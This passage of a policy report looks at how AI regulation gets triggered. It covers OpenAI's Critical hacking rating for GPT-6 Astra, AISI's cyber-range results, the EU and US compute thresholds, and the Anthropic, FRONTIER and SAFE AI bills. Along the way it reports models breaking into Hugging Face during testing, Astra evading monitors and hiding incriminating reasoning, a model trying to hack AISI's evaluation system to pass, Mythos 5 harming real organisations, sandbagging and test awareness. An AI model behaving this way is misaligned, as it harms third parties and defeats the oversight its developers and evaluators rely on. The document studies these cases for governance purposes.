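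The monitoring takes a lot of computing, roughly 20 per cent of the amount used to run the models it watches. It covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, has tools. For Astra, OpenAI extended it to every use with tools. The company had previously monitored only the work it considered riskiest. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what that model could do. Any safeguard that starts only above a measured level of ability can fail in the same way, so it makes sense to keep basic monitoring on for every powerful model.

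#### The Critical designation

The evidence for the designation was strong but did not match the definition exactly. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, though OpenAI suspected that the model had memorised some of the flaws from its training data. The expert-run trials were more convincing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), staff gave Astra a goal and the source code of a widely used browser, then left it to work without hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

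Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. It saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI had to judge whether these results amounted to "many hardened" systems, and decided that they did. That was the cautious reading, but by then it had little consequence for OpenAI, which in the same announcement judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. The release followed two days later.

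A Critical finding on 6 August would, on the plain wording of the framework's strictest instruction, have required a halt until OpenAI had specified adequate standards. The initial finding of "cannot rule out" instead let OpenAI continue the compliant work and spend 26 days strengthening its protections before it confirmed the rating. OpenAI also imposed restrictions before confirming the rating, which the wording did not require. A drafter who wants both early action and a firm halt should write them as separate steps, each with its own standard of proof.

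OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It announced the rewrite on 18 August, but two weeks later it was still judging Astra by the 2025 definitions. So it was working out the details of its Critical safeguards when it already had a model that needed them. Rules for the next threshold are best finished when a model crosses the threshold below it. For hacking, that would have been in February 2026, when OpenAI first deployed a model it treated as High.

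#### What the trigger changed

Some of the slowdown would probably have happened even without the finding about Astra. Fortune (2026) described it as the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety, and news coverage linked the pause to both Astra and the Hugging Face break-in. According to OpenAI's account of 1 September, the company halted some training for two weeks after the break-in to make its training systems more secure. OpenAI attributed the general slowing of its research to both events, so outsiders can't tell how long the large training run would have waited without the Astra finding.

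The broader monitoring of Astra, the extra protection for its weights and the terms of its release can be traced more clearly to the finding. OpenAI at first restricted advanced hacking work to a small group of testers, and planned to give defenders wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests on tasks that required a demonstration attack, Astra completed 2.4 per cent under its normal restrictions and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue access.

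The restrictions depend partly on the model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI has further filters behind these refusals. Monitoring is less reliable than it was. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. A rule that requires monitoring should therefore also require the developer to check that the monitors still work on each new model.

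#### Who could have overruled it

A committee of OpenAI staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews test results and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a designee makes all final decisions and can accept any remaining risk. Company leaders appoint the group's members for one year at a time and can make decisions without its participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

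Under the framework, the chief executive could have ended the restrictions on 8 August, and only the board had the power to stop him. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, which would have made such a reversal embarrassing, and staff can report violations of the policy, but neither measure gives outsiders any power over the decision. It is encouraging that OpenAI followed its own trigger. However, its models had just broken into another company, which gave it good reason to look careful, so its conduct in a quieter month would be a better test of the framework.

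Late in September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to provide structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. The proposal moves away from thresholds for this kind of decision. The training run itself is the trigger, so the developer would have to argue for safety even if no test had shown any danger. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and was still writing the framework that would codify them.

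### Expert triggers in European law

The European Union's AI Act gives an outside body some of the power that OpenAI's framework keeps inside the company. It places extra duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", broadly those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. If the provider thinks its model is an exception, it has to make the case. The presumption works like a "not ruled out" standard, except that it is triggered by the amount of computing used in training rather than by a test result.

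The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute. The criteria include the model's size, its benchmark results and how many people use it, so wide use could help a model qualify. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for designation or poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. As with the *AI Kill Switch Act*, officials can receive a clear warning and still do nothing. A drafter could narrow that discretion by requiring a published decision within, say, 30 days.

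Once a model crosses the Act's threshold, the provider's main duties are to test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act does not specify which safeguards a particular ability requires. Companies set those out in their own documents, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets European and Californian requirements. Unlike a purely voluntary framework, the Act lets the Commission demand information, fine the provider, and restrict or recall a model.

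The Act's duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but under its timetable the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, five days before OpenAI's announcement about Astra. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of December 2026, there is therefore little evidence of how quickly a warning from the panel would lead to action.

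### Training compute as a stand-in for ability

Legislators use training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, because they can state it as a single figure and a developer can estimate it before training starts. A capability evaluation is only possible once there is a model to test. More compute has also generally produced more capable models, so a compute threshold is a simple way to identify the companies that ought to be testing, without making small developers prove that modest models are harmless.

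Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. An ability that took 10^26 operations would then take 10^25 after about two years and one month. A fixed compute threshold would miss more and more dangerous models over time, while still catching older, less efficient ones that had become harmless by comparison.

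In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year were trained with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so most of that year's Claude models apparently fall outside the definition. The European threshold is ten times lower and may still cover them. Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' compute had typically been too high, so a regulator needs the developer's records to classify models reliably.

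Training compute also doesn't measure what a model is good at. Two models trained with equal compute could differ greatly in hacking or biology, depending on their training data. The training total excludes the compute used to run the model afterwards, which can affect its performance. When testers gave GPT-5.3 Codex a larger token budget, it managed hacking tasks that were more than three times as long.

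Compute is still useful, and Kaplan himself called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. It works better for deciding who has to run tests than for deciding which safeguards a model needs. A drafter could also count a company's total research computing, or its spending, instead of the operations in one training run. A developer that finds a more efficient method would still be covered, because it would need a large research budget to find the next one.

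In September 2026, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory federal safety rules with capability as the main trigger. Such rules would suit OpenAI fairly well, since it already runs the tests and wrote one of the best-known sets of thresholds. That advantage is a reason for the law to specify who sets the thresholds and who checks the results, though it is no reason to reject the rules.

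## Checking whether the measurement can be trusted

Even with an honest assessor, a rule can fail if the test is bad. A bad test can cause a false alarm, where the rule takes effect although the danger is absent, or a missed alarm, where it takes effect too late or not at all. Even readers who can't run the test can find signs of most testing errors in the published results.

### Errors in the test itself

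Testers may miss a danger because they don't draw out everything a model can do. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 AI models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that cheap supporting software then brought other models up to a similar standard. A regulator who had restricted only Mythos would have overlooked models that an attacker could improve just as cheaply. A score that is still rising when the test stops is the usual sign that testers have underestimated a model.

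When a test is saturated, models of clearly different ability all score near the maximum. A useful report therefore includes tasks that the best model failed. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63 per cent of the Easy challenges, 30 per cent of the Medium, 39 per cent of the Hard and none of the Elite, so the test can still measure improvement. Oddly, Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium, as did the older GPT-5.6 Sol by a smaller margin. Irregular's labels evidently don't match what these models find difficult, so anyone drafting a rule should be wary of a threshold worded as "solves Hard challenges".

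The test may also measure a skill that does not translate into harm. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the British government's technology department (DSIT) and its cyber security centre (NCSC), cautions that a high benchmark score does not necessarily mean a model can find and fix real vulnerabilities. The two bodies had specialists try frontier models on the government's own public code instead. A high score warrants this doubt when there has been no trial on real systems and no comparison with what people can already do without the model.

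Finally, a model can pass by cheating. AISI once set up a hacking test incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model being tested tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to get into AISI's evaluation system, which set off a security alert. If it had succeeded, a careless tester might have recorded a pass. Booz Allen guards against part of this problem by scoring a model on its actions recorded in network and computer logs and ignoring what the model claims.

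### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

AISI's simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges, are among the most demanding public tests of hacking ability. A model has to work through a whole network by itself, linking many steps and recovering when one fails.

The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended network with a planted route through it. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, so 3 in 10 probably understates its ability.

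*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how testers group the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones and score a model's progress through them. These partial scores suit a trigger with a safety margin, because they rise before any model completes the attack.

AISI warned in April that undefended networks would soon be too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps on its hardest network so far, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research and took five months to design, build and secure. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the network's protections, including a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on individual machines. AISI did not plant an attack route through the network. The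 models started without login credentials and were told only to gain administrative control of the research systems.

| Network | Model | Successful runs | Median time and cost | Plausible true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | – | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – | 26–88% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
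| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours, $429 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 | 74–100% |

The last column gives the 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from the counts, assuming the runs are independent. The two Mythos Preview intervals overlap so much that the rise from three successes to six could be luck, but luck could not explain the Astra results. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

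Zero Energy was therefore too easy for the best models the first time AISI used it. Success rates on it cannot distinguish the two Astra models, although time and cost still can. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took the five hours quoted in the headline and cost about $50. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, some coverage wrongly compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the test, which is a different task from passing it.

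#### The limits of the Zero Energy result

AISI tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off. This is the right way to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because a thief who stole the weights could remove the safeguards too. But it does not show what a member of the public could do with the released model, so a regulator also needs a test with the safeguards on.

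The network had automated protection but no security staff and no AI system responding to intrusions, so the result does not show whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access for long. One important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked any security updates released since the start of September.

A setup error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the network's outer machines, which AISI had meant to require. AISI describes this as starting from assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had access. The error matters a lot for claims about breaking in from the internet, but less for the comparison with April, because The Last Ones also starts after an attacker has gained access. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

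Some differences from a real company could have made the models' task either harder or easier. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and little of the old equipment that most firms accumulate, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that the models could compromise a more secure network without human help, by routes nobody had planted. AISI thinks this supports OpenAI's Critical rating. The result fits the part of the Critical definition that concerns new kinds of attack, but success on one simulated network is much weaker evidence that the models would succeed against many real systems.

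The result does not show that anyone could use the public version to break into a company. It also does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol cannot solve Zero Energy, since AISI accepts that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have been enough. AISI cannot say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so a drafter cannot use the two results to calculate a doubling time for the warning-time formula.

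### Models that suspect a test

In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it stays within its instructions when it has the chance to break them, whereas Zero Energy tests ability.

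A model's suspicion that it is being tested undermines tests of behaviour more than tests of ability. If a model behaves well while it suspects a test, the tester cannot tell whether it would behave as well in real use. But a model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, whether or not it suspected a test. A failed attempt is less informative, because the model may have underperformed on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. In December 2025, AISI used an auditing game to evaluate ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

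In both kinds of test, then, suspicion mainly makes the reassuring results less trustworthy. This is a problem for a "not ruled out" trigger, which depends on those results.

A model can consider that it is in a test and then do exactly what it would have done anyway, so the 96 per cent figure is not the share of results that are worthless. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 came closer to measuring influence, using tools that read the model's internal activity. The audit connected awareness of a test with a concrete choice the model made in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. But it did not establish how much behaviour changed or in which direction. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) asks the company to find out. A tester could start by running the same scenario in more and less realistic versions and reporting the difference.

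An incident at AISI in July 2026 shows why measurements need checking. AISI had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access, then its standard practice. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better when investigators examined the case. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test.

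A model's stated belief that nothing is real is also a poor reason to discount its bad behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

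Testers may find it harder in future to detect when a model suspects it is being tested. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. If the figure for the next model is below 96 per cent, that could therefore mean that the model suspects tests less, or only that less of its suspicion is visible.

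### The difficulty of tying security to a test

Reassuring results were also becoming harder to obtain because the models were getting better. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, explained the problem in a 2025 talk, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*. Companies were mostly arguing that their models were safe because they could not do the dangerous thing. To support that argument, they needed tasks the models failed. METR had spent months building AI research tasks meant to fill a human expert's eight-hour day, but models already did roughly as well on them as the experts did in their first two hours. Painter suggested that some triggers might have to use other evidence, such as incident reports, and that developers would have to rely more on monitoring and internal controls.

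Companies often asked him which test could stand in for each threshold, and whether a test measured any danger beyond what someone could already do with an internet search. He also worried that companies would publish long evaluations that nobody outside the company read closely. He wanted independent researchers to make the tasks harder until the model began to fail, to check whether the testers had found the limit of its ability.

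Staffing was another difficulty. Some frontier developers had fewer than 30 employees, and one person told Painter that meeting the security requirements might mean taking the whole team off research. Preventing a hostile state from stealing a model's weights is even harder, and experts disagree about whether any company can do it for long. If nobody knows how to build the safeguard, the response lag has no upper limit, so no threshold is early enough and the rule can only stop development.

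A developer in that position will look for a way out, particularly if a rival already has the same ability. Early versions of these policies let a company continue if it thought the danger was already intolerably high and that stopping would make it worse, as long as it told the authorities and called for state intervention. Painter thought this escape clause needed much more detail about what the company would owe the government, its staff and the public. Without that detail, a company could invoke the clause mainly because a competitor was ahead.

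### Thresholds that move

Companies can also avoid a trigger by changing the threshold as their models approach it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that they act as though they had written their commitments several years ago. In 2020, people might have agreed to pause if an AI system behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims, escaped containment in a toy experiment, or showed some ability to act as an agent. The essay argues that models have since done, or nearly done, all of these things, and no pause has followed. It calls for development to stop until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and companies have put them in place. On this view, it is enough that a model looks potentially dangerous, even if it hasn't definitely crossed each threshold.

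This is a fair description of how people get used to things. It works less well as a rule, because nobody signed those commitments in 2020, and anyone writing them now can pick lines that models have already crossed. Some of the lines were also poor guides to danger. "Some degree of agentic capabilities", for example, would cover an ordinary coding assistant. Escape from containment was a much better guide, since the models that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a real test.

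The reply is that thresholds should change as understanding improves, and Painter's experience is an example. Early policies referred to a model's ability to spread across the internet and pay for its own computing through fraud. He came to worry more about AI that automates AI research, because such AI would make other dangerous abilities hard to rule out. Revisions of this kind can make a policy stricter.

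A change to a threshold deserves suspicion when it loosens the rule, comes from the company that is about to cross the threshold, and follows a test result. The rule's drafters can address most of this concern by applying changes only to models that testers have not yet examined, and by requiring developers to publish each new model's result against both the old and new thresholds so that readers can see how far the threshold has moved.

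### A checklist for judging a test result

A judge or regulator who has to decide whether a result should trigger a rule can check five things.

1. **Independence.** Find out who chose the assessor, who paid, and who could stop publication. AISI is part of the British government, but it still needed OpenAI to provide an unreleased model. SpecterOps' *Secure your AI Enterprise* says the firm, which helped build Zero Energy, belongs to an OpenAI access programme. That tie is minor, since AISI ran the test, but the report should disclose such ties. METR's position also needs care, because it advises companies on safety policies as well as testing models. A legal right of access would help, because a developer could then not punish a critical assessor by withholding its next model.

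2. **Access before release.** AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI published its system card on 17 November, and AISI published its results on 1 December. Four days would have been very little time to build new safeguards if the result had come as a surprise. A regulator who waited for the published report would have acted two weeks after the system card appeared. The assessor should report to the regulator privately as soon as the test ends, and the rule should hold back release until the regulator has replied.

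3. **Repeat tests.** The assessor should examine the version that the developer will actually release, and test again after important updates. In April, Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, an AISI network that includes industrial systems. By May, AISI had seen a newer version of the same model finish it in 3 of 10 attempts. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Moore’s Law* (2026) warns that organisations which reassess the threat only when a major model comes out may be checking too rarely.

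4. **A stated margin of error.** This matters most when a model fails. Ten failures in ten runs show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that its success rate is below 26 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 failures in a row, which would cost some $50,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price per run, and probably more because failed runs tend to use the whole budget. Even at 1 per cent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The report should also say how much the score might rise with better tools or a larger budget, which no number of identical runs can reveal.

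5. **A default when results are unclear.** An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run on Zero Energy, and AISI reasonably left it out because the other eleven had all succeeded. If several runs had failed, leaving one out could have changed the verdict. The assessor should therefore report every run, and the rule should specify before testing begins what happens if too few of them finish. For hacking, the safer default is to keep the safeguards on, up to a deadline, while the assessor repeats the test.

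## Writing a trigger that fires on visible harm or imminent danger

A drafter who distrusts test results can tie the rule to visible harm or imminent danger instead. Courts are used to deciding how many people died, how much money people lost and whether worse harm was about to happen, and politicians can explain such a rule to voters in a sentence. But it is hard to draft, because almost every term in the definition affects how long the government must wait before acting.

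This section's worked example is a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and Politico published in October 2026. Its figures come from California law.

### Incident reports in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and certain serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

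Developers have 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. Four kinds of event count:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury;
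- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can happen before anyone is harmed. If a thief has copied a model's weights but not yet used them, the theft is not a reportable incident, even though the developer can never get the copy back. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the policy paper behind the draft bill, drops the requirement of harm and counts any unauthorised copying of the weights, and other drafters should do the same.

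New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments have brought its definitions close to California's, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a company can delay the deadline by investigating slowly. Anthropic's framework keeps California's 15 days but starts them once the developer has facts that would lead it to reasonably believe an incident has happened. Combining New York's 72-hour deadline with Anthropic's starting point would be better than either rule.

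Neither law lets the state halt a model when a report arrives. The reports are mainly meant to inform later policy, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks. But SB 53 could easily miss useful evidence. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody and caused no known damage close to $1 billion, so it would count only if it met the test for deception. LawAI, a legal research group, warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that state laws may be ill-equipped for similar events and that the European duty to report also has important limits.

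### The Anthropic draft, term by term

Anthropic's draft goes further than SB 53 because it would let the government block a model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could do this only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

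**Size of harm.** A numerical threshold gives a court something definite to apply, but the law also has to make clear what counts towards it. Under SB 53's "single incident" wording, 10,000 separate attacks that each cost a small business $200,000 might never qualify, even though they would cost $2 billion in total. A drafter can avoid this by writing the trigger to add up harms that share a cause, such as one model or one flaw in its safeguards.

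Fixing the size of the harm also leaves open how probable it must be. Suppose that a needless halt would cost $200 million and that a justified one would prevent all the damage. Under the earlier rule for acting under uncertainty, a halt is worthwhile if the danger is more than 20 per cent likely when the damage would be $1 billion, but more than 0.4 per cent is enough when it would be $50 billion. A judge who requires the same certainty in both cases will require too much for the larger danger or too little for the smaller one.

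Limiting the trigger to a closed list of causes protects developers from a regulator who dislikes a model for some other reason. But the list covers only what the drafters thought of. A power to add causes, subject to a vote in the legislature, would solve most of this problem.

In ordinary negligence law, harm is **foreseeable** if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected harm of that general kind. Expert evidence can meet this fairly low standard. A developer that has published test results showing a model breaking into hardened systems can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen a cyberattack.

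**Imminent** is the hardest term to satisfy. A dangerous capability can exist for months while no one is about to use it, and a developer can argue that harm from an unreleased model depends on a release, an attacker and a failure of the safeguards. If the developer then publishes the weights, the danger may well be imminent, but a court order can no longer recall them.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 has a more useful definition. It treats a danger as imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm immediately, or before ordinary enforcement procedures could remove it. Whether a danger is imminent therefore depends on how long the response takes. If building safeguards takes six months, a danger likely to arrive in four is already imminent. An AI bill that used the same test would leave the government time to act.

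Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine the companies' models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours. Commerce would then petition a federal court, and a judge would decide. The 72 hours run from the end of the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), so the deadline doesn't limit how long the assessment takes.

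Suppose that the assessment takes ten days, the evaluator uses its full three days, Commerce spends three weeks preparing its case and the judge takes two weeks to rule. The order would come after 48 days, whereas OpenAI restricted work on Astra within a day of its own finding. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, hacking ability would grow by about a quarter in those 48 days. For the order to come in time, the trigger would have to fire at about 79 per cent of the dangerous level, which is earlier than the everyday meaning of "imminent" allows.

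The draft is thus a hybrid. Like a capability threshold, it relies on specialists to find the danger, but the government can't act on their finding until the danger is almost visible. Neither of the main events of summer 2026 would clearly have met its conditions. In early August, Astra was still unreleased and its danger unconfirmed. The Hugging Face break-in had one of the listed causes but was apparently far too small.

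### The advocates' objections and Anthropic's reply

Safety advocates attacked the draft within days. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence and no official standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer companies the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The audited company may also pay the evaluator, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. An evaluator who wants to be hired again may still be reluctant to find a danger.

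The court procedure drew the angriest response. A judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

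The draft would also override some state laws, and it was written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought the draft would probably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. Commerce could not set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so any tightening would need another act of Congress, which is a serious defect when AI ability doubles every few months. Hashim did credit the draft with better provisions than FRONTIER on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

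*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement defending the draft by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino argued that courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but he accepted that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He compared the procedure to urgent cases in workplace and chemical safety, and said the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion came directly from California law.

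Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, replied that a government should be able to halt a frontier model first and argue afterwards, because some AI disasters would be permanent. He noted that even the workplace law lets a court issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. He also worries that this power could be abused, so he wants a formal procedure that companies can quickly challenge in court.

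After the Commerce Department's controls in June, Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved, since an administration could use a power to halt models to punish a company it dislikes. But Anthropic's own framework suggests a better approach for cases of imminent catastrophic risk, in which an agency's order could take effect provisionally and lapse after a set period unless a court upholds it. The company would get its hearing without leaving the public exposed in the meantime.

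The framework also lists inadequate evaluation as a possible ground for action. An agency could bar a developer from deploying further models if the developer had not completed the required evaluations, or if the evaluator had too little time or access. The government would not need to prove any danger, so a company could not gain from limiting the evidence.

Cimino called the language on preemption, the overriding of state law, "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. The new wording would make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's capacity to shut a model down. He also thought it was probably time to reconsider the size thresholds. He offered only further dialogue on blocking models, the most disputed part.

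### What evidence the other proposals require

By early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier AI. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in what the government would need to know before it could act.

| Measure | What would let the government act | What it could then do |
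|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | A reportable incident, usually one that has already caused harm | Receive a report, and seek penalties if the developer fails to make one |
| Anthropic draft | Foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, proved to a judge | Block a model by court order |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evidence that a model is dangerous, drawing on independent audits but no binding federal safety standard | Block the model |
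| MONITOR Act | A developer wants to release an advanced model; no sign of danger needed | Withhold approval |
| SAFE AI Act, ordinary power | A model fails government safety standards or seems unacceptably dangerous | Block its release |
| SAFE AI Act, emergency power | "Serious and immediate danger" | Order a halt |
| California's recommendations of 18 November | An emergency | Order an immediate shutdown |

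Hashim and colleagues describe the revised FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive of the three, since a regulator would have audits to read but no federal standard to measure a model against. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, specified more of the auditor's role. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that licensed auditors would have checked large developers twice a year and would have had to refer violations involving imminent catastrophic risk to the attorney general.

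A definition can also keep a trigger from firing. The July version of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Like California's definition, this would exclude most of 2026's Claude models, so an emergency power limited to frontier models would not cover them, whatever an audit found.

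Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act reverses the burden of proof. The trigger is a developer's wish to release a model, which requires approval first. This works much like the "not ruled out" wording for an expert trigger, except that it applies to every advanced model. The approach is weak before release. An approval rule would not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the models that carried it out were being tested at the time.

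The SAFE AI Act comes closer to covering that period, because government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use as well as before release. Its ordinary trigger applies safety standards to test results, and a separate emergency trigger is for danger that is already close. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors' announcement, describes the emergency power as targeted at "serious and immediate danger". Because most of the standards would not apply for 18 months, the law would at first work mainly as a late trigger.

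The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could also use the act to limit how fast a company's models gain ability, even before a dangerous model exists. None of the other measures would allow this.

California's recommendations would give the state a shutdown power, which SB 53 lacks. How early the state could use it depends on the definition of an emergency. If the legislature borrows SB 53's list of incidents, officials will usually have to wait for harm, but they could act before anyone is hurt if the definition includes a confirmed capability that the developer cannot contain. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) similarly argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that kill-switch proposals in general leave it unclear who can order a shutdown, what it covers and when it is justified.

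News of a dangerous capability also moved legislators. According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Claude Mythos's hacking abilities had persuaded her to support the Great American AI Act. She and Representative Jay Obernolte released the draft before the Hugging Face break-in. But the demands grew after that summer's incidents. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited the incidents in a letter asking Senate leaders for binding safety standards written by the government and mandatory independent audits. The Anthropic draft, which leaked a month later, left Commerce unable to set such standards.

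### The case for waiting

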